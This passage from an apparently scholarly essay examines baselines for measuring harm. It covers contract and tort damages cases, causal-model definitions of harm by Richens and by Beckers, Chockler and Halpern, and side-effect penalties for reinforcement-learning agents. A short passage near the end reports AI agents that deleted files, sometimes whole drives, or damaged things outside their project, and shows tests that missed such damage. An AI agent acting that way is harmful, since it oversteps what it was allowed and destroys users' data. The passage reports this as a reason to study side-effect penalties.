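| Restitution | The seller keeps nothing that the buyer gave him | 20 | 15 behind |

The reliance measure can cover more than a return to the status quo. Fuller and Perdue describe it as putting the buyer back where he was before the promise, but they add that people also rely on promises by giving up other opportunities, and that nothing in the definition excludes these. Suppose the buyer turned down another seller who would have supplied the same machine for 110. Without the broken contract, he would have been 25 ahead instead of 35 behind, so his reliance loss is 60. If the other seller had also charged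 100, the loss would be 70, the same as under the expectation measure. Fuller and Perdue say that the two measures would always coincide in a perfect market, where anyone who makes one contract gives up another just as good. Their example is a doctor who charges the full fee for a missed appointment. The doctor seems to be claiming the promised fee, but could reasonably say that the charge replaces what another patient would have paid.

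The reliance measure can also exceed the expectation measure if the buyer made a bad bargain. Suppose the machine would have been worth only 90 to him. He would have lost 25 even if the seller had delivered, so the breach cost him only 10 of the 35 he spent. If the court awarded him all 35, he would be better off than if the seller had kept the promise. Fuller and Perdue think courts should normally refuse to do this. In their example, a contractor has spent $5,000 on a job that would have lost him $1,000, and they expect most courts to award him $4,000. They don't think courts would usually deduct the expected loss from a restitution claim, so the buyer would do best to ask for his 20 back.

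The victim of a breach must also take reasonable steps to reduce the loss. If the buyer can still buy the machine elsewhere for 110, he would end up 5 ahead instead of 35, so the damages fall from 70 to 30. The baseline stays the same, but the law compares it with the position the buyer would be in if he had taken reasonable steps, whether or not he did.

### Compensation for something the buyer never had

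In the original example, 35 of the 70 replaces money the buyer spent, and the other 35 is profit he never received. If the seller had promised nothing and kept the machine, nobody would say the buyer had lost 35. The promise makes the unreceived benefit count as a loss, as the collapse argument implies, and in this case hardly anyone denies that the seller owed the benefit.

Fuller and Perdue doubt that paying for a lost expectation is compensation. They call it "a queer kind of 'compensation'" to give a plaintiff something he never had. On their view, the buyer has suffered a loss only by comparison with an "unstated ought", so a court can't find the loss by examining his finances alone. They also think the restitution interest has the strongest claim, followed by reliance and then expectation. If the seller takes 20 from the buyer, a gap of 40 opens between them, but if the buyer wastes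 20, the gap is only 20. A buyer who is merely disappointed has lost nothing he had, so his claim is the weakest, yet courts normally use the expectation measure.

They consider several explanations for this. People who are let down feel that somebody has taken something from them, but the law provides no remedy for many broken promises that cause just as much resentment. The agreement itself usually doesn't settle the matter, because most contracts don't specify what should happen if a party breaks them. In a credit economy, businesses treat an enforceable promise as property, so a breach reduces their wealth. But the promise has this value partly because courts enforce it, so the value can't explain why they do.

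The explanation Fuller and Perdue find most promising combines this last point about credit with a practical one. It is hard to prove everything that someone did, or didn't do, because of a promise. The full value of the promise is easier to establish and is the figure most likely to cover these hidden losses. Awarding it also lets people act on business agreements without collecting evidence in case something goes wrong. Fuller and Perdue compare the rule to fining a driver who runs a red light when no other car is in sight. Klass, in *Fuller & Perdue*, thinks readers often overlook this part of the article, which separates the reason for an award from the way it is measured. A court can give the buyer 70 to protect his reliance.

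The explanation works much better for business deals than for promised gifts. In an American Law Institute debate that Fuller and Perdue quote, an uncle promises his nephew Johnny $1,000 for a car, and Johnny buys one for $500. The contract scholar Samuel Williston said that if Johnny had done what his uncle expected, the uncle should pay the full $1,000, because a promise is either binding or it isn't. Another speaker thought justice required only $500. Johnny gave up no other bargain and his reliance is easy to prove, so the practical reasons for awarding more than $500 don't apply to him.

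But Fuller and Perdue make the expectation measure seem stranger than it is. Courts also award injured people the wages they would have earned, which they never had either. The contract case is special because the comparison depends on a duty from the start. The buyer would have had the machine only if the seller had kept his promise, whereas an injured worker would have earned the wages whether or not anyone owed them to him beforehand.

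*The Expectation and Reliance Interests in Contract Theory*, a reply to Fuller and Perdue's article, blames the article more than any other work for leaving scholars unable to explain contract law in its own terms. A lawyer using those terms could say that the buyer of a machine acquired a right to it when the seller made the contract, so the breach took away something he already had. This makes "compensation" a natural word for the award, but it still uses a right to explain the loss, which is most of what Fuller and Perdue claimed.

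### Events after the wrong

When a court works out how things would have gone without a wrong, it may face preemption, where something else would later have caused the same loss. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1970), a careless driver left Baker with a stiff leg that reduced what he could earn. Before the trial, a robber shot Baker in the same leg and surgeons had to amputate it. The driver argued that he owed nothing for the period after the shooting, since Baker would by then have lost the leg anyway. The House of Lords rejected this argument.

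To see why, suppose Baker could have earned 100 a year when healthy, 80 with a stiff leg and 50 after the amputation. The robber is liable for only 30 a year, because Baker was earning 80 when he was shot. If the driver's liability ends with the shooting, nobody pays the other 20, even though Baker would have earned 100 if neither man had wronged him.

*Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1981) reached the opposite result from *Baker*. A butcher slipped at work because of his employer's breach of duty, and the back injury halved his earning capacity. Three years later, before the trial, he developed an unrelated disease of the spine that would have ended his working life anyway. The House of Lords held that the employer owed nothing for lost earnings after that point. Courts always reduce awards for future earnings to allow for the chance of illness, unemployment and early death, and the Lords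 saw no reason to guess about an illness that had already developed. They criticised the reasoning in *Baker* but didn't overrule it.

We can get both results by asking how the victim would have fared if *nobody* had wronged him. Baker would have had two good legs, while Jobling would still have had the disease. This is the wider entitlement baseline that resolved the case of Tahzib's attackers C and D, and Lord Keith came close to adopting it in *Jobling*. An awkward consequence is that if lightning had destroyed Baker's leg instead of a robber, the driver would have stopped paying, even though the driver's conduct and Baker's condition would have been the same.

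One can defend the difference without the wider baseline. If the driver had been careful, the robber would have shot a healthy man and owed him 50 a year. The driver's carelessness therefore reduced Baker's claim against the robber by 20, whereas nobody has a claim against lightning. This defence helps only if the robber could have paid. Courts haven't been eager to extend *Baker*. In *Heil v Rankin* (2000), the Court of Appeal counted the chance that a policeman would later be wronged at work among the ordinary risks that reduce an award.

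The same question came up for contracts in *The Golden Victory* (2007). A company had chartered a ship until December 2005 but wrongfully ended the charter in December 2001. The contract allowed either side to cancel if certain countries went to war, and the company would have cancelled when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in March 2003. The House of Lords voted three to two to limit the owner's damages to the period before the war.

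Suppose the owner could only hire out the ship again for 10 a month less. Its loss would be 480 over all 48 months, but only 150 over the 15 months before the war. Lord Bingham, who dissented, wanted to value the charter at the time the company broke it, when war was only a possibility. If the chance of cancellation was then one in ten, the remaining charter was worth 150 + (0.9 × 330) = 447 to the owner.

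Everybody in the case agreed that the baseline was performance of the contract. They disagreed about whether to value that performance using what people could foresee in 2001 or what the court knew later. Bingham's approach makes liability more certain and doesn't reward delay. Under the majority's approach, a company that settled promptly would have paid about 447, while one that held out until the war would have owed 150. The majority's approach fits Parke's rule better, though, because even if the company had kept its promise, the owner would have received nothing under the charter after March 2003. In *Bunge v Nidera* (2015), the UK Supreme Court unanimously followed the majority.

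### Advice that turns out to be wrong

Sometimes a court accepts that a wrong caused a loss but makes the wrongdoer pay for only part of it. Suppose a valuer carelessly says that a house is worth 100 when it is worth 70. A lender relies on the valuation and lends the buyer 80. The buyer doesn't repay, house prices fall, and the lender sells the house for 40. The lender would not have made the loan if the valuation had been correct. Under the tort rule, the lender's loss is therefore 80 − 40 = 40, ignoring interest.

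If a valuer carelessly overstates a property's price by 30, a lender who relies on the valuation can recover at most 30 from the valuer. This limit comes from *South Australia Asset Management v York Montague* (1996), known as SAAMCO. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that someone who supplies information for another person's decision is responsible for the consequences of the information being wrong, not for every consequence of the decision. He gave the example of a mountaineer who asks a doctor about his knee before an expedition. The doctor carelessly says the knee is fine, and on the expedition the mountaineer suffers an injury that has nothing to do with his knee. The doctor isn't liable, even though the mountaineer would have stayed at home if the doctor had been careful.

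We can get the figure of 30 by adding a second comparison, with a world in which the valuation was true. If the house had been worth 100 and its price had fallen by the same 30, the lender would have sold it for 70 and still lost 10, so only 30 of its loss of 40 is due to the error. The lender recovers the smaller of two shortfalls. The first is how much worse off it is than if the valuation had been careful, and the second is how much worse off it is than if the valuation had been true. For instance, if a correct valuation would have led it to lend 56 instead of nothing, it would have lost 16 anyway, so the first shortfall and the award would be only 24.

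The result of the second comparison depends on how much value a house worth 100 would have lost. The real house lost three-sevenths of its value. If a house worth 100 had lost the same proportion, it would have sold for about 57, the lender would have lost 23, and only 17 of the actual loss would be due to the error. The SAAMCO limit avoids this problem by using the size of the error on the day of the valuation.

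A lender could object that the limit is arbitrary, since a careful valuer would have saved it from the whole loss. One can reply that the lender asked the valuer what the house was worth, not whether prices would fall, and that it would have borne the risk of a fall on any other loan. This is a good reply, but it relies on what the valuer undertook to do. The counterfactual baseline alone can't separate the 30 from the remaining 10.

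The Supreme Court made this dependence explicit when it restated the limit in two judgments in June 2021. Judges now ask what risk the adviser's duty was meant to guard against, and use the comparison with true information only as a check. In one of the cases, *Meadows v Khan*, a woman had asked doctors whether she carried the gene for haemophilia, and her doctor wrongly reassured her. She later had a son with both haemophilia and autism. With the right information, she would have ended the pregnancy and avoided the costs of both conditions. The doctor had to pay the £1.4 million attributable to haemophilia, but not the costs of autism, which would have raised the total to £9 million.

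The other case, *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton*, shows that the limit doesn't always reduce an award. Accountants had wrongly told a building society that it could use a certain accounting method for its interest-rate contracts. When the mistake was discovered, the society had to close the contracts early, which cost it more than £32 million. The Court held that this was the risk the society had asked the accountants about, and reduced the award only because the society was half to blame.

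### Predicting a child's earnings

Courts rely on statistics about other people to estimate a young child's lost earnings, because the child lacks the earnings record that an injured adult usually has. In *G.M.M. v. Kimpson*, Weinstein (2015) had to decide which statistics a jury in New York could use. A boy not yet four had absorbed lead dust in a rented flat, and the jury found the landlord liable for injuring his nervous system. The landlord's side argued that the boy would probably not have earned much anyway, because he was Hispanic. Its economist reported that only 13.1% of Hispanic men had a bachelor's degree or higher in 2013.

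The boy's father had a bachelor's degree and his mother a master's. An expert for the family looked at 14 relatives and found that all had finished high school and about 60% had a bachelor's degree. The landlord's own economist put the boy's lost earnings at about $2.5 million if he would otherwise have finished college, and about $1.4 million if he would have stopped after high school. Weinstein told the jury to ignore the statistics for Hispanics and consider the boy's own family. The jury awarded $2,005,000 in total.

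Weinstein drew on his ruling in an earlier case, in which he had refused to use an injured African American man's race to lower the estimate of how long he would live. He objected to such adjustments partly because they can be inaccurate. The category "Hispanic" includes people with jobs as different as gardener and professor, and differences between such groups often shrink or disappear once researchers take income and education into account. He also held that reducing damages because of race or ethnicity violates the constitutional guarantees of equal protection and due process.

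The first reason was enough in this case, because the facts about the boy's family predicted his future better than his ethnicity did. The family's expert said leaving ethnicity out would make no material difference to his opinion. But suppose two children have equal abilities and similar families, and discrimination would have reduced one child's lifetime earnings from $2 million to $1.6 million. The more accurate the prediction, the more certain it is that that child is awarded $400,000 less in damages. The tort rule seems to require this result, since the child would not have earned that money anyway.

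To keep discrimination out of an award for lost wages, a court has to leave it out of the baseline. A judge in Washington did so in a 1991 case that Weinstein cites, refusing to count present or future discrimination. *Baker v Willoughby* offers some support, because there too the court declined to let one wrongdoer benefit from another's wrong. But it is hard to decide how much discrimination to remove. If we also remove the effects of past discrimination on schools, housing and parents' jobs, we have to imagine a quite different society, as critics of an unjust status quo do. Excluding race from the calculation is easier than working out what everyone would have earned without racism.

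Another argument, about incentives, doesn't depend on any view about the victim's true loss. Weinstein quotes the legal scholar Martha Chamallas, who points out that lead poisoning mainly affects poor minority children. If courts use race-based tables, injuring these children costs less, so their landlords have less reason to remove the lead.

Weinstein's ruling didn't decide whether courts may use separate tables for men and women, and because he was a trial judge, it doesn't bind other courts. In California, *Senate Bill No. 41* (2019) added a section to the Civil Code saying that damages for lost earnings "shall not be reduced based on race, ethnicity, or gender". The Legislature cited a survey in which nearly half of forensic economists said they considered race when projecting an injured person's earnings, and 92% said they considered gender. Stanford Law School's *California Bars the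 Calculation of Tort Damages Based on Race, Gender and Ethnicity* (2019) calls the law the first of its kind, and Counsel Stack's *Cal. Civil Code § 3361* (2019) shows the same wording in the 2026 code.

The section doesn't specify which figure should replace the one it forbids. Suppose men earn $2 million on average over a lifetime, women $1.6 million, and all workers $1.8 million. A court can't base an injured girl's award on the $1.6 million average for women. It could use $1.8 million for every child, but a boy might then complain that it had reduced his award because of gender, since the average for men would have given him more. Using $2 million for everyone would avoid that complaint but would make defendants pay more than the average child would have earned.

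The section also does not mention parents' education or income. Evidence about individuals can reproduce past inequalities in damages, just as group statistics can. Weinstein's approach of looking at the particular family helped the boy in his case, but it would lower the award for a child whose parents left school early, even if they left because of discrimination.

### Earnings after an early death

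UK Supreme Court judges disagreed over a similar problem in *CCC v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2026). A girl suffered a severe brain injury at birth in 2015 because of negligence that the hospital trust admitted. She will probably live only to 29. Both sides agreed that without the injury she would have had a normal lifespan and worked until 68, and that her lost earnings up to age 29 came to £160,000. They disagreed about the "lost years" after 29.

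English courts already compensated adults and adolescents for earnings in their lost years, but since a 1981 Court of Appeal decision they had refused to do so for young children, reasoning that a young child has no dependants and never will. In February 2026, the Supreme Court overruled that decision by four to one. Lord Reed, who gave the main judgment, held that the loss is the child's own, so it makes no difference whether anyone would have depended on her income. The majority also rejected the argument that a young child's earnings are too speculative. The parties had agreed on a figure for her earnings up to age 29, and the same evidence could support an estimate for later years.

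To calculate the loss, a court takes the yearly income the person would have had, subtracts what she would have spent on living, and multiplies the result by a figure based on the number of lost years. The court reduces this figure because she receives the money early and all at once. For example, if she would have earned £30,000 a year after tax and spent half of it on herself, a multiplier of 20 gives £300,000. The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial judge to decide whether she should receive anything for the lost years, and if so how much.

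Lady Rose, who dissented, objected to the assumptions this calculation needs. If a court knows nothing about a child's abilities, it has to predict her earnings from her gender, family background and social class. Lady Rose thought this contradicted the principle that damages compensate the loss of a particular person. She also thought the calculation could be unfair to defendants. New Law Journal's *'Lost years' precedent overturned* (2026) quotes her as saying that a successful family is likely to increase the award, but if the family is unsuccessful, the court may use average earnings instead.

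Rose accepts that courts make the same assumptions about earnings during a child's lifetime, but she justifies this by the child's need to pay for care. Her objection to relying on class is serious, but awarding nothing for the lost years isn't neutral about the uncertainty, because it assumes zero earnings for a child who would almost certainly have earned something. Using the average earnings of all workers, whatever the child's family, would be fairer to defendants and to poorer children, though less accurate for some individuals. The Court heard little argument about methods of calculation and didn't settle the matter.

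It also left open whether the child has lost the income she would have received at ages she won't reach, or her earning capacity, considered as an asset that the injury damaged at birth. This resembles the dispute in *The Golden Victory* over whether the owner had lost the hire payments or a charter that was valuable on the day the company broke it. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *Supreme Court Holds That Damages for Lost Years Can Be Awarded* (2026), Lord Reed indicated that a future appeal might reconsider the basis for these awards, and Lord Burrows hoped that one would. For now, a child with a shortened life can claim for the lost years on the same terms as an adult if she can prove the loss.

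## Writing the baseline into a causal model

To work out an injured child's lost earnings, a court has to estimate what the child would have earned without the injury. A structural causal model is a mathematical tool for describing what would have happened in cases like this. It consists of variables, an equation that fixes each variable's value from the values of its causes, and background factors that the equations don't explain. The equation for the dying flowers, *D* = *H* × (1 − *W*), comes from a simple model of this kind. To find out what would have happened otherwise, we keep the background factors as they were, set one variable to a different value and solve the equations again. If we don't know the background factors, we assign probabilities to their possible values and average the results.

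In 2022, two groups of researchers used causal models to define harm. Both were concerned with automated decisions, in medicine and driving for example, where a program can't rely on an informal sense of harm.

### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the counterfactual comparative account, but they replace "had the act not occurred" with a default action, which whoever applies the definition has to choose. Let *U*(actual) be the person's utility after what the agent did, and *U*(default) the utility the person would have had, with the same background factors, if the agent had taken the default action. The harm is

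max(0, *U*(default) − *U*(actual)),

and the expected harm is the average of this quantity over the possible background factors. Cases in which the person ends up better off count as zero, so one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. The survival rates are the same, but Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically favour treatment 1.

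The model has three independent background factors. Half of the patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Survival has a utility of 1 and death 0, and the default action is no treatment. Under treatment 1, only patients who are resistant and not robust die, and they would have died untreated, so the expected harm is 0. Treatment 2 harms the patients who are both robust and allergic, so its expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

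Treatment 2 therefore kills twice as many people as it harms, because the disease would have killed half of the allergic patients anyway. Those patients count as unharmed, just as Batman did when his heart attack came shortly before the cannonball.

Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the change in expected utility compared with the default action. This change is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2). An agent who only maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. To make the agent averse to harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

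Giving a death under treatment 2 a lower score than a death under treatment 1 may be easier, but it can fail when the population changes. Suppose that in a new population treatment 1 kills some robust patients, treatment 2 kills only patients who would have died anyway, and both survival rates are still 80%. The lower score now favours the more harmful treatment, and the change can't be detected from the survival rates. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild assumptions, maximising any objective that depends only on actions and their outcomes will lead to needless harm after some change in the environment.

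They also apply their measure to aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia and related disorders, using a statistical model that other researchers had fitted to clinical trials. The default action is a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest average effect on symptoms is 19.3 mg a day, and with λ = 100 the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Lowering the dose from 19.3 mg can halve the expected harm while reducing the effect by 0.2%, or cut the harm by 90% while reducing the effect by 2%. But the expected harm at 19.3 mg was already small. Their formula and parameters put it at about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an average improvement of about 10 points. The model also leaves out side effects, which are the harms most patients would worry about.

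### A default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, measure harm from a default utility instead, which is a level of well-being rather than an action. Suppose an act *x* leads to an outcome *o*, and let *d* be the default utility. The act harms a person if there are an alternative act *x′* and an outcome *o′* such that

- **H1.** the utility of *o* is lower than *d*, and
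- **H2.** *x* rather than *x′* causes *o* rather than *o′*, and the utility of *o* is lower than that of *o′*.

The harm is *strict* if, in addition,

- **H3.** the utility of *o* is no higher than that of the outcome *x′* would actually have led to.

H3 is a separate condition because their test for causation, like Halpern and Hitchcock's, lets us hold other variables at their actual values when we replace *x* with *x′*. The cannonball didn't kill Batman, since he was already dead. If we hold fixed that it didn't kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so by this test the heart attack caused his death.

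H2 formalizes a definition of harm by the philosopher Thomas Bontly. Beckers and colleagues add H1 to separate harming from failing to benefit. When Batman keeps his golf clubs, Robin is worse off than he would have been with them, so H2 holds. But if the default utility is Robin's utility without the clubs, H1 fails and Batman hasn't harmed him. Now suppose Batman is a professional golfer who has bought clubs for Robin, his longtime caddie, at the start of every season. Beckers and colleagues find it plausible that the default is then for Robin to receive clubs, in which case Batman harms him by keeping them. Similarly, a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. The equations and utilities can be the same in both places, with only the default differing.

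They say that nothing in the original story suggests that Robin is "entitled to expect" the clubs. This phrase combines the two meanings of "expect" that caused trouble for Nozick. After years of presents, the caddie can predict another one, but it is less clear that he has a right to it.

Their example of a self-driving car shows what H3 adds. The car finds a stationary vehicle ahead and steers into a safety fence, which injures its driver, Bob, less than hitting the vehicle would have. His utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle, and the default is 1. H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. For H2, we imagine that the car doesn't steer into the fence, but we hold fixed that it didn't hit the vehicle. Bob is then unhurt, so steering into the fence caused his injury and harmed him. But if the car had driven straight on, it would have hit the vehicle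 and left him at 0, so H3 fails and the harm isn't strict. The manufacturer can say that the car harmed Bob but was justified.

Bob disagrees, because he thinks the car should have alerted him. The manufacturer had allowed drivers ten seconds to react, and the crash was eight seconds away, so the car's software didn't include alerting him as an option. If we add that option to the model, and Bob is right that he would have steered around the vehicle unhurt, H3 holds and the harm is strict. The verdict therefore depends on which alternatives the model includes, as well as on the default.

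### How much harm?

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, a sequel that they later expanded, measure the amount of harm as

max(0, min(*d*, utility of *o′*) − utility of *o*),

using whichever *o′* gives the largest figure among those that meet the causal condition. In other words, the harm is the shortfall from the default, or from the best relevant alternative if that is lower. Suppose the customary tip on Alice's bill is $20, but she has only $5 and the restaurant takes only cash tips. If she leaves all $5, she doesn't harm the waiter. If she leaves $1, the harm is $4, not $19.

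They apply this formula to the two treatments, using a cure as the default. Treatment 2 now harms every patient it kills, or 20% of the total, because it causes their deaths even if the disease would have killed them later. Treatment 1 harms patients who die under it but would have survived treatment 2, which is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the total. On the same assumptions, giving no treatment harms 46%, since 50% of untreated patients die and 92% of those would have survived at least one of the treatments.

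| Choice | Survival | Harmed, with no treatment as the default action | Harmed, with a cure as the default utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 20% |

Beckers and colleagues object to the third column because it implies that a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody. They add that giving no treatment would then be preferable to treatment 2. That is true only if the hospital aims only to minimise harm or gives harm a great deal of weight. Under the rule Richens and colleagues propose, treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and giving no treatment scores 0.5, so giving no treatment scores higher only if λ is greater than 3. But it still seems wrong to say that a hospital with an effective treatment harms nobody by withholding it.

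The default utility can also change which choice is least harmful. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery has a 90% chance of a full cure (1) and a 10% chance of death (0). With full health as the default, the expected harm is 0.5 for the medicine and 0.1 for surgery. If the patient has got used to the medicine and we set the default at 0.5, the figures are 0 and 0.05. Minimising harm therefore means choosing surgery in the first case and the medicine in the second, although the treatments are the same. Beckers and colleagues welcome this, because it can be reasonable not to gamble when a good enough result is certain.

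They are less careful about the default in a case where a hospital could kill a healthy man, Billy, and use his organs to save five dying patients. They take the default to be that everyone continues in their current state of health, and conclude that leaving Billy alone harms nobody. This conclusion follows only if "current state" includes the course of the patients' illnesses, which ends in death. If it means the patients' health today, the patients fall below the default when they die. Using Billy's organs would have prevented this, so H1 and H2 imply that the hospital harms all five by leaving him alone. The phrase "status quo" is ambiguous in the same way.

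For policies that affect many people, Beckers and colleagues let the modeller give small probabilities more or less weight than they would have in a simple sum of expected harms, and add a penalty if the harm falls disproportionately on one group. The weights help to explain why people ignore the risk of a fatal crash on an everyday drive but fear an equally small risk from poisonous gas. That doesn't mean the drive is less harmful, and they accept that policymakers have to decide how far to follow people's reactions.

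### The allergic patient

The main argument for a default utility over a default action uses the case of a doctor who correctly prescribes a medicine. The patient has a very rare allergic reaction, which is much worse than the original illness. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient. But the obvious default action is to follow clinical guidelines, which the doctor did, so the patient is no worse off than under the default action and the harm is zero. A default utility avoids this problem because the reaction leaves the patient below the default, whatever doctors usually do.

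Richens and colleagues reply that the default action isn't meant to be the right thing to do. We should compare the medicine with no medicine to find out what it did to the patient, and the harm then appears. If we want to know whether the doctor did worse than the guidelines required, we should compare the prescription with the guidelines, and zero is the correct answer. This meets the objection, but "Did the doctor harm the patient?" has no answer until somebody says which comparison they mean.

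To deal with preemption, they also define *path-specific harm*. We change the action as before, but let the change affect the outcome only through some of the causal routes between them. Suppose Bob has $2 and Alice steals $1, which prevents Eve from stealing both dollars. Without Alice's theft, Eve would have left Bob with nothing, so by the ordinary measure Alice did no harm. If we block the route through Eve's behaviour, Bob would have kept his $2 without Alice's theft, so the theft did $1 of harm.

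In another story, Eve is about to torture Bob to death. Alice can't stop her, so she shoots Bob to give him a painless death. The equations are the same as for the theft, with utilities of 2 for survival, 1 for a painless death and 0 for death by torture. This time Richens and colleagues leave the route through Eve open, because Alice fired to spare Bob the torture. With that route open, she does no harm. Her motive is a sensible reason to treat her differently from a thief, but it isn't part of the model. Beckers and colleagues complain that the choice of routes gives modellers too much freedom to get the results they want. Their own conditions count both stories as harm but not strict harm, which is more principled but misses the difference between robbing Bob and sparing him torture.

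Richens and colleagues also give counterexamples to the default utility. In one, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. The officer couldn't have saved him. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't shoot, and imagine that the officer attempts a rescue, the soldier lives. H1 and H2 therefore imply that the officer harmed him. H3 holds too, because the soldier would also have died if the officer had attempted a rescue.

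In another counterexample, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, and Eve then robs him, which she wouldn't have dared to do if he had been holding a club. For the robbery to count as a harm, Bob's default utility must be higher than his utility after it. But then Alice's decision also counts as a harm, although she owed him nothing. Default actions avoid this problem because we can choose different ones for Alice and Eve, whereas a single default utility for Bob applies to both.

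In a third case, Bob has $100, Alice steals $40, and Eve takes pity on him and gives him $40. With a default of $100, H1 fails and the theft counts as harmless. To get a harm of $40, we would have to set the default at $140, more than Bob ever had. This seems the most damaging of the three cases, because Eve's kindness shouldn't change what Alice did. Path-specific harm gives the right figure if we block the route through Eve's gift.

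### What the data leave open

Both definitions require a model of how each person would have fared under different actions, but we only see the result of one. A trial of the two treatments could establish that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with either treatment. These figures are consistent with an expected harm of anywhere from 0 to 0.2 for each treatment, because anywhere from none to all of the 20% who die under treatment might have survived untreated. The difference between 0 and 0.1 comes from Richens and colleagues' assumptions about how the treatments work. They suggest using the upper limit when the model is unknown, which is cautious but makes the two treatments look equally harmful.

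Li, Wu and Shi (2026) face the same problem in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where they train decision-making programs with a penalty for the "harm rate", the proportion of people whom an action leaves worse off than a reference action would. To estimate this rate, they have to assume how closely a person's results under the two actions are correlated, which they cannot learn from any data. Suppose the average result is 1 for a new treatment and 0 for the reference treatment, with a standard deviation of 1 for each. By their formula, the new treatment harms 24% of people if the results are uncorrelated, and about 1% if the correlation is 0.9. Li and colleagues sensibly recommend trying a range of correlations.

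In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI system whose internal model correctly predicts the effects of its actions. They prove that someone who observes only the system's behaviour can work out a range for how much harm the model attributes to a decision relative to a baseline decision, but generally not the exact amount.

One response is to stop comparing individuals' possible outcomes. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) contrasts the counterfactual definition with "interventionist harm", which depends on utility across a population. Interventionist harm is easier to estimate, but if only survival matters, it can't distinguish treatment 1 from treatment 2, and the counterfactual definition was introduced to make that distinction.

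A related debate in precision medicine is about how much weight to give these comparisons. As Beckers and colleagues describe it, Dawid and Senn would treat a patient whenever treatment improves the average result, while Mueller and Pearl want to give the probability of harm more weight than the probability of benefit. Both sides use non-treatment as the baseline.

### Choosing the default

Neither group has a general rule for choosing the default. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to the person applying the definition, and Beckers and colleagues expect reasonable people to disagree about it. Both groups regard this flexibility as an advantage.

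A causal model helps locate disagreements. Bob and the manufacturer can see that they disagree about whether alerting him was an option, and two people who disagree about the waiter can see that they are using different defaults. But they still have to choose a baseline. Richens and colleagues say that Alice doesn't harm Bob by keeping her golf clubs, because she has no obligation to give them to him. If she were a shop clerk and Bob had already paid for the clubs, the default would be to hand them over. This is the entitlement baseline, and it is circular for a designer who wants to work out what a program owes people by measuring harm, because it already depends on what they are owed.

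We can check this with the farmer, measuring utility in units of water and assuming that the owner could have released up to 3 units. The farmer received 7. With a default utility of 6, 8 or 9, the formula in *Quantifying Harm* gives a harm of 0, 1 or 2, the same losses as the inaction, normality and entitlement baselines. It gives no reason to prefer one of these baselines, but it does improve the status quo baseline. With last month's 10 units as the default, the harm is 2 rather than 3, because the owner could have raised the supply only to 9 and the drought caused the loss of the other unit.

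The choice of default action matters even in the example that Richens and colleagues use to introduce their definition. Treatment 1 is less harmful than treatment 2 if we compare both with no treatment. But suppose a hospital already uses one as its standard treatment and is considering a switch to the other. If treatment 1 is the default action, treatment 2 harms the 16% of patients who die under it but would have survived treatment 1. If treatment 2 is the default action, treatment 1 also harms 16%.

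## Baselines in penalties for AI side effects

To make an AI agent averse to harm in the way Richens and colleagues propose, its designers have to specify how well off each outcome would leave the people it affects. Designers of side-effect penalties try to specify less. They penalize the agent for changing its surroundings, assuming that most large changes nobody asked for are bad. But a change, like a harm, has to be measured against a baseline, so these penalties need one too.

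In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximize reward, which is calculated by a formula its designers wrote. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that earns reward for getting from A to B quickly. A vase stands on the shortest route but isn't part of the formula, so the agent loses no reward by walking into it. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would then have to think of everything else the agent might break.

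Agents built on language models cause similar damage to computer files. Of the 207 incidents and exploits in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 39% involved deletion, sometimes of a whole drive, and 42% involved harm outside the project the agent was working on. Developers can easily miss such damage if they test only whether the agent completed the task. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), for example, the automatic tests checked only whether the requested result existed at the end, so an agent that also created an unwanted second record still passed.

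### Putting a price on change

With a side-effect penalty, the agent's total reward at each step is

*r* − β × *d*(*s*, *b*),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the state that the agent's action leads to, *b* is the baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* deviates from *b*, and β is a weight that the designers choose. Suppose walking round the vase costs the agent 2 points of task reward and the penalty for breaking it comes to 5. The agent will walk round. If it earns 50 points for making an omelette, it will still break the eggs. An absolute ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette as well.

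Krakovna and colleagues compare three deviation measures. Two of them use *R*(*x*, *y*), which measures how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. It is 1 if the agent is already in *y* and 0 if it can't reach *y*. In the discounted version, it also falls with each step needed to reach *y*, so reversible changes are penalized too.

- *Unreachability* is 1 − *R*(*s*, *b*), or how hard it is to get back to the baseline.
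- *Relative reachability* is the average of max(0, *R*(*b*, *z*) − *R*(*s*, *z*)) over every possible state *z*. It measures how many states have become harder to reach than they would be from the baseline.
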